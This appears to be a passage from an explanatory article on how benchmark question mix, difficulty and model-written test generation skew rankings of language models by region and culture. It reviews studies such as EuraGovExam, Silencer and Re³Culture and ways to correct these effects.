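Individual models can swap ranks, as in the example of A and B. Gaperon-8B scored 51 percent on Europe and 50 percent on North America, while the American Llama-3.1-8B scored 48 and 57 percent. On a test with 10 percent North American questions and the rest European, Gaperon would lead 50.9 to 48.9. If the North American share were 78 percent, as in ListQA, Llama would lead 55.0 to 50.2.

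The questions were in French, and many of the European ones concern France or Belgium, so a model trained on more French text has an advantage wherever its developers work. These results therefore don't show that a company's location gives its models local knowledge. The cause makes no difference to someone choosing a model from the total score, because a French quiz would still favour some models over others that know more about the United States.

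### Harder questions or unfamiliar regions

A model may score badly on a region because of gaps in its knowledge or because the questions about that region are harder. Africa, for example, was among the lowest-scoring regions in ListQA, but in the French quiz, all three groups of models did better on Africa than on Europe. The North American models averaged 61 percent on Africa and 53 percent on Europe.

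The models' higher scores on the African questions probably reflect easier questions rather than better knowledge of Africa than of Europe. Mosolova and Seddah point out that the African questions cover well-known subjects such as ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include French cheeses and largely forgotten comedians. All 30 models failed a question about the colour of a Belgian beer's label.

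The format of the questions can have an even larger effect. For *EuraGovExam*, Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from official civil service exam materials in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. They gave each question to 28 models as a scanned image in the original language, with no separate text. The table shows four of the models.

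| Model | Taiwan | European Union | Japan | All five regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.3% | 89.5% | 56.7% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 89.0% | 31.3% | 68.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1 percent on Taiwan's exams and 31.3 percent on Japan's. Another table in the paper gives 97.5 and 29.6 percent, a similar gap. The two Gemini 3 models would take the top two places among the four models if the test covered only Taiwan and the European Union, but they take the bottom two across all five regions.

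Ignorance of Japan probably doesn't explain the low score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same company, scored 87.6 percent on the same exams. Kim and colleagues blame the difficulty of reading the pages, which can have vertical text and small pronunciation guides beside the characters. That may be right, but GPT-5 and the older Gemini evidently handled those pages. A score of 31 percent is also not far above guessing. The scoring program marked missing or wrongly formatted answers as wrong, so some of the failures may be unrelated to Japanese.

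The exams also differ in subjects and difficulty, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The European questions are official samples, not questions from exams that candidates sat. A regional gap in these results therefore reflects differences in knowledge, language, page layout and the habits of each country's examiners.

Difficulty alone doesn't change a ranking, however. Fifty questions defeated all 28 models, and 30 of those came from India. They lowered every model's score but couldn't put one model ahead of another. A region's effect on the gap between two models is its share of the questions times the difference in their accuracy there:

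effect = w × (a − b)

If Taiwan, the European Union and Japan each supplied a third of a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 0.2 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro on the Taiwan questions, 0.3 lower on the European Union questions and 18.8 higher on the Japan questions. Japan's third of the test would account for almost all of the difference between the two models' overall scores.

This makes it safer to compare models within a region than to compare regions. If two models answer the same questions about Kenya, the difficulty is the same for both, although the format may suit one better. Comparing a model's scores on Kenya and France requires questions that match in subject, form and difficulty, which none of these four tests provides.

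Publishing separate scores for each region would let readers apply their own weights, but only if each region has enough questions. On 120 right-or-wrong questions, chance typically moves a score near 50 percent by four or five points. ListQA has only three questions about Nigeria, so a separate score for Nigeria would be almost meaningless. Nigeria has nearly 3 percent of the world's people, so weighting the test by population would make each of those three questions worth almost one point of the total score, more than 80 times its current weight.

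## What happens when a model writes the test

A model that writes a test determines which regions the questions cover. It can also make the questions easier, record wrong answers as correct, and use wording that suits some models better than others. Researchers have measured these effects by comparing model-written tests with human-written ones. The choice of test-writing model affects scores and sometimes changes which model ranks first. These experiments don't show whether the test-writing model's preference for certain countries or values causes these differences.

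### Questions about Indonesian crackers

The experiment most relevant to cultural bias comes from *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024). Twelve native speakers and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Indonesia. They wrote in Indonesian, the national language, and in Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. The speakers and the model worked from the same list of 150 concepts in each of five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities.

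For the concept "kerupuk" (crackers), a person wrote a question about kerupuk rambak, one particular kind, while the model generated one about the usual main ingredient of crackers. The model's question is relevant to Indonesia, but people who have never been there might well get it right. The researchers also found that human writers used words such as "cimol", a street food made from tapioca flour, while the model generated general questions about well-known concepts.

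The human questions also used more distinct words, 8,596 against 6,677. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were about a third more human questions, and a larger set contains more distinct words whoever writes it.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo adapt questions from an English test for Indonesia, then translated the results into Sundanese with Google's translation service. They checked samples of both kinds of model-written question for errors, including minor ones.

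| Share without errors | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written from the concepts | 69% | 51% |
| Their answer options | 93% | 59% |
| Questions adapted from English | 75% | 15% |
| Their answer options | 63% | 39% |

Many of the errors would hardly affect a score. More than half of those in the Indonesian questions written from the concepts were typos, and the Sundanese options often contained Indonesian. But about 6 percent of the Indonesian option sets and 8 percent of the Sundanese ones were invalid, mostly because they had no correct answer.

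When the model adapted questions to an Indonesian setting, it changed snow to volcanic ash and a beaver to a Komodo dragon. It used the Komodo dragon so often that the researchers described this as a bias towards one entity. This resembles the preference for Japan in CROQ, but on a smaller scale.

The models that Putri and colleagues tested generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on those written by people, although the gap tended to be smaller for stronger models. The researchers chart the gap but don't give exact figures. Correcting the errors in GPT-4 Turbo's questions made little difference to the scores, so the errors don't explain the gap. It probably exists because GPT-4 Turbo's questions are more general. A model may therefore score high on such a test by knowing general facts, such as what crackers are made of, without knowing much about Indonesia.

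People supplied the concepts, so the experiment shows how GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about the subjects it was given, but not which subjects it would have chosen. The human-written questions aren't a neutral picture of Indonesia, since all but one of the writers came from Java.

*CultureSynth* (2025) had a model write cultural questions from vetted facts. Native speakers reviewed a sample and rated 95.8 percent of the questions clear and 98.8 percent of the answers good, but only 83.5 percent of the questions relevant to the culture they were meant to test. The ratings don't measure whether people would have asked something more specific, since a general question about crackers could be rated clear, relevant and well answered.

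### Valid questions that are too easy

Model-written questions also tend to be easier than human-written ones on subjects unrelated to culture. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities in a text. The scores below show accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

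| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points, and the ranking stayed the same. CondaQA became only a little easier, but GPT-4o went from last place to first. How much easier a test becomes evidently doesn't determine whether the ranking changes.

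CondaQA also has a stricter score, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for four versions of the same passage. By this measure, Llama fell from first place on the human-written sets (51.2 percent) to last on the model-written ones (36.4 percent). But there were only 43 human-written sets and 44 model-written ones. With so few, chance alone would typically move each score by seven or eight points, so the new ranking is cause for concern but not a firm result.

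GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions, and the three OpenAI models took the top three places on this stricter score. This might suggest that models from the same company as the question writer have an advantage, but GPT-4 Turbo itself gained less than the other two.

A panel of 16 language researchers didn't notice a loss of quality. Of the CondaQA questions they saw, they rated 64.5 percent of the model-written ones valid, compared with 58.1 percent of the human-written ones, and often preferred the model's. Gill and colleagues think the model followed the instructions more literally, whereas people added variety that made the questions harder. Selection may also have contributed, because Gill's team kept model-written questions only if at least two of three people agreed on the answer, which would tend to remove difficult questions as well as ambiguous ones.

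### When rankings of language models disagree

Companies often pair a language model with a search system that finds relevant documents for the model to read before it answers. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether such systems rank in the same order on model-written questions as on human-written ones. The study used four document collections, two of them from a software company, each with about 100 questions written by people and 100 by GPT-4o.

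They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs. If the two tests rank five pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

In the first experiment, all the systems used the same language model but retrieved different numbers of passages. The two kinds of test mostly agreed on how the systems ranked, with an average τ of 0.84 when answers were scored by one measure of shared wording and 0.67 by a measure of similar meaning. In the second experiment, the systems used the same search settings but different language models. The two kinds of test produced substantially different rankings, and some values of τ were negative.

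The human questions were often vaguer. One was how many state parks there are in Virginia, while one of GPT-4o's was which award a particular actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that simple, specific questions hide differences between language models but matter less when only the search settings vary. GPT-4o was also one of the models in the second experiment, so its own style may have helped it. With only four or five systems per ranking, a single swap changes τ a lot, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance.

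### Why tests based on documents agree better

Model-written tests can agree well with human-written ones when both draw on the same documents. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, took passages from 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. Models read each passage, listed topics in it and wrote a question on each topic. The researchers then compared how 13 models scored on the new questions and on the human-written ones.

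For multiple-choice questions pooled from five generators, the rank correlation with the human-written questions was 0.91 and the score correlation was 0.74. The rank correlation dropped to 0.61 for questions without answer options.

The results still depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100 percent, and the correlation between scores fell to 0.28. Its questions were very long, and the extra detail may have helped models find the answer. When the small Llama-3.2-3B wrote the questions, the rank correlation was only 0.25.

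Some of the agreement comes from the study's design. A model had reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, which made them more like the model-written ones. Using a different model for the rewording hardly changed the results, though. The 13 models also ranged from very small to very large, and models that differ greatly in ability are easy to rank.

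A second trial avoided the first of these problems. Majurski and Matuszek had an open OpenAI model write questions from textbooks in six subjects, then compared models' scores on these questions with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The correlation was 0.78 and the rank correlation was 0.83. The researchers read 120 of the questions and found that 111 had correct answers, an error rate of 7.5 percent.

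Documents help because they supply the subject and the evidence for the answer, which leaves the generator fewer choices. For the same reason, the good results don't show that a generator would choose subjects fairly on its own. The documents largely determine which countries appear, as in YourBench, so a sample of web pages would reproduce the web's uneven geography.

### How a model gains from its own test

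A generator can have an advantage on a test it wrote even if everyone else also finds the test easy. Yuan and colleagues measure this self-bias by comparing the model with a group of reference models:

relative score = the model's accuracy / the reference models' average accuracy

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66 percent on its own test, where the average is 60, and 70 percent on a human-written test, where the average is also 70. Dividing each score by the test's average gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00, and the model's self-bias is the difference, 0.10. The division prevents an easy test from looking like favouritism.

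Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on a test of general academic subjects. The researchers then estimated how much of this bias came from each part of the generator's work. To isolate the effect of the answers, for example, they kept the human-written questions and replaced only the reference answers with the model's own.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | General subjects |
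|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Measured self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the measured total, so they must overlap. But providing the answers clearly has the largest effect.

A model that writes a test's answer key tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. If it writes the answers to 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, it might later give the same 80 correct answers and repeat 15 of the mistakes, for a score of 95. A better model that answers all 100 questions correctly would score only 80, because the key is wrong on the other 20.

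A model's regional gaps in knowledge could affect the tests it writes. If its answer key has more errors about Tanzania than about Italy, its questions about Tanzania will be less reliable and will probably give the model a larger advantage when it takes the test.

A preference for certain countries would matter most in the choice of questions, and the measured effect of that choice was small. However, the tests covered mathematics and academic subjects that the researchers had specified in advance. The effect could be larger for a quiz about everyday life, because the model writing it has much more freedom in what to ask. The estimate of this effect also depends on OpenAI's o3-mini, which was used in place of human annotators.

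### The model as writer and as judge

Some tests have no fixed answers, so a model also has to judge the responses. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated judging from question writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and all three then translated the texts into English.

Self-bias here is the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other models give it. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For example, if a model ranks itself 1.2 on average and the others rank it 1.6, its self-bias is −0.4. In the writer-only condition, an independent program rather than a judge model scored the translations.

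| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writer and judge | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When each of the three models had both roles, it ranked itself first on average over the four languages. Quality alone can't explain this, since the three can't all be the best translator.

Xu and colleagues say that the two biases compound, which is true in the sense that adding the judge's role made the bias larger for all three models. But the two effects don't simply add up, because when the models only judged translations of texts written by people, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.44, more than when it had both roles.

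A model's advantage on tests it wrote seems to come from its limited ability in the language. In Bemba and Aymara, each model repeated its own phrases, even in texts on different topics. Some texts broke down, and 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts repeated short sequences of words at least ten times. Each model also translated its own broken texts better than other models did. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was small and had no consistent direction.

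Texts were also easier to translate when a model wrote them together with their reference translations than when it wrote only the texts. The researchers conclude that the model avoided material it couldn't translate well. By analogy, a model that has to supply both a question and its answer might prefer countries it knows well, but the study didn't look at countries.

The pattern was less regular in a second task, open-ended chat. Gemini's self-bias was close to zero in English and −0.39 in Bemba, whereas GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both. Developers have the strongest reason to let a model write a test in languages with few human-written ones, and a model's advantage can also be largest in those languages.

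### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured which countries or values the generators favoured. They show that the choice of generator affects the results, but most of the effects have explanations other than cultural or regional bias. GPT-4o's rise from last place to first on questions about negation has nothing to do with geography. A generator that repeats its own mistakes could distort a test even if the test covered every region evenly.

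A direct experiment would have several models from different countries each write, say, 1,000 questions about everyday life, from a prompt that names no country. People who don't know which model wrote a question would label the country it is about, correct its answer and mark what it assumes about matters such as family or religion. The same group of models would then take all the tests, along with one written by people from many countries.

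The weighted total from the North American example makes it possible to separate the effect of the regional mix. Let w be each region's share of the model-written test and v its share of the human one. Let a be a model's accuracy on the generator's questions about that region, and b its accuracy on the human questions. The difference between the two totals then has two parts:

effect of the mix = (w₁ − v₁)a₁ + … + (wₙ − vₙ)aₙ

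effect of the questions = v₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Suppose 80 percent of a generator's questions concern the United States, compared with 50 percent of human-written ones. A model scores 90 percent on the generator's American questions and 60 percent on its others. On the human-written questions, it scores 85 and 50 percent. Its overall score is 84 percent on the generator's test and 67.5 percent on the human-written one. The larger share of American questions accounts for 9 points of the 16.5-point difference (0.3 × 90 − 0.3 × 60), and easier questions within each group account for the other 7.5.

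Researchers could repeat the calculation for each pair of models. If two models swap places only because of the first part, the generator's regional mix caused the swap. If they still swap places after reweighting, the questions themselves caused it.

Values need to be treated differently, because a question can contain an assumption without belonging to a region. People could write a counterpart for each loaded question. For example, a question about the best age to leave home might be paired with one about the best time to move back and look after one's parents. If swapping the two versions changed which model scored higher, the assumption in the original would be affecting the ranking.

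### What pooling can correct

In Silencer, Yuan and colleagues' remedy, the generators first correct their questions by sharing their lists of topics, rewording one another's questions, and rechecking their own reference answers against the others' answers. Silencer then combines questions from several generators, taking more from those that seem more reliable. The table averages the published results over mathematics, general subjects and commonsense reasoning.

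| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with a human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.104 | 0.71 |
| With the three corrections | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Corrected and pooled | 0.016 | 0.83 |
| Corrected, pooled and weighted | 0.007 | 0.86 |

Pooling produced most of the reduction in self-bias. The corrections removed about a fifth of the bias, and showing the generators one another's topics, the step closest to broadening coverage, reduced it by only 2 to 7 percent when used alone. The whole procedure uses about 30 percent more tokens.

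Much of the benefit of pooling comes from dilution. With three generators, each model wrote about a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.10 should fall to about 0.033. The measured bias was 0.031. With seven generators, dilution would reduce it to 0.014, but the measured bias was 0.008, so pooling does somewhat better than dilution alone.

Pooling questions from several models works because their individual peculiarities differ, but a preference that all the models share doesn't cancel out. Suppose 30 percent of a test's questions should be about the United States. If three models write sets with 10, 30 and 50 percent of the questions about the United States, pooling equal numbers from each gives 30 percent. If the sets have 60, 70 and 80 percent, the pool has 70 percent, and adding more models like these won't bring it closer to 30.

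Shared preferences are a realistic concern because most models in CROQ favoured Japan, and Chinese and American models largely agreed on general moral questions. If the same preferences appear in the questions models write, using an additional model from another country to write questions would do little to balance them. It might help more on subjects such as Taiwan, where the country in which a model was made matters.

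The weighting could make a shared preference worse. Silencer gives a generator more weight when its test ranks models much as the pooled test does, because such generators usually have less self-bias. But suppose six generators write mainly about rich countries and a seventh covers Africa well. If some models know much more about Africa than others, the seventh generator's test will produce different scores from the rest, and the procedure will use fewer of its questions.

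Measuring self-bias wouldn't reveal regional bias in the questions. If every model wrote questions only about the United States and all of them knew that country equally well, none would gain an advantage on its own test, so self-bias could be zero even with most of the world missing. Agreement with a human-written test is a better check, but only if that test covers a reasonable mix of regions. The human-written standard for general subjects was MMLU-Pro, which grew out of MMLU, and MMLU's culture-dependent questions are mostly about the West.

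Selecting more varied questions is another partial remedy. Xu and colleagues chose the 50 of each model's 200 texts that were least like the rest. In the writer-only condition, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.24 on its most repetitive texts to −0.17 on the most varied ones. GPT-4.1's shrank from −0.30 to −0.20, and Claude's went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. The filter detects repeated strings of characters, so it could still keep 50 questions about Japan if they were worded differently.

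### Quotas and native speakers

Fixed quotas deal with uneven coverage directly. If a developer requires ten questions about each of twenty countries and checks that the generator followed the instruction, the questions can't cluster around a few countries. The developer still has to decide whether to set the quotas equally, by population, or in some other way.

Quotas by topic also ensure that every listed topic appears, but they too may miss concerns that are not on the list. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 write 1,000 questions on each of 13 topics from the World Values Survey, including religion and migration, with 260 survey items as examples. They used the questions to train the model rather than to test it.

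A quota doesn't ensure variety within a country. The model that kept mentioning Komodo dragons was already writing about Indonesia. Persona prompts have a related problem, as the generic questions in CUEST showed.

Quotas can also increase the number of wrong answers, because they make a generator write more about places it knows less well. Suppose 5 percent of its reference answers are wrong for well-documented countries and 25 percent are wrong for other countries. If those other countries account for 5 percent of the questions, 6 percent of all the answers are wrong. If a quota raises their share to half, 15 percent are wrong. A fairer mix therefore needs more checking, preferably by people who know the places in question.

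Native speakers can write questions as well as check them. In Putri and colleagues' experiment, native speakers wrote more specific questions, which were generally harder for the tested models. The human-written set cost a little over 3,000 dollars for almost 3,000 questions, or about a dollar each, which is affordable for two languages but adds up quickly across a hundred. The researchers suggest having people revise a model's questions instead, which would be cheaper. Revision can easily correct a typo, but changing a question about crackers in general into one about kerupuk rambak practically means writing a new question.

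The choice of native speakers also matters. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaires about values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. By their measure, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, almost as much as the countries did (0.354). A few graduates from the capital may therefore write good questions but still leave out much of what matters elsewhere in the country.

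### Screening questions about values

Yao and colleagues also developed a way to choose questions that reveal differences in values, as part of a dataset called Re³Culture. They began with questions and statements from real chats, public documents and earlier datasets, including some that models had written. A series of four automatic checks then reduced the collection:

1. GPT-5.2 decides whether values, rather than facts, determine the answer.
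2. The same model searches the web for signs that people in the country really face or discuss the situation.
3. Several models answer as members of different cultures, and a question stays only if their priorities differ enough.
4. A question must involve a conflict between values that established theories of culture recognise.

People from each country made the final choice of questions. They rated each question on its importance in their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and whether it arises in real life, and used only questions they rated at least 4 on all three.

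The first check works fairly well. Of 100 questions that people had labelled, it kept 50, and 43 of those depended on values. But it rejected 12 of the 55 it should have kept. These figures don't show whether the screening would change a model's score or rank.

The third check has a more serious weakness because it relies on models to predict where cultures disagree. Yao and colleagues found that simulated answers vary less than people's do. The simulations also matched adults under 45 better than older people, and Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. If older and younger people disagree about a question but the models give the same answer for everyone, the check removes the question before anyone from the community sees it. The people who can reject bad questions at the last step have no way to restore it.

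Researchers could look for such losses by skipping the third check for a random sample of questions and having people rate those too, or by letting participants add their own situations. Participants' choices suggest that this would be worthwhile. Singaporeans chose questions about religion and about politics more often than the four-country average, by about two percentage points each, and Chinese participants chose family questions slightly more often. These differences are small, but everyone was choosing from questions that had already passed the models' checks.
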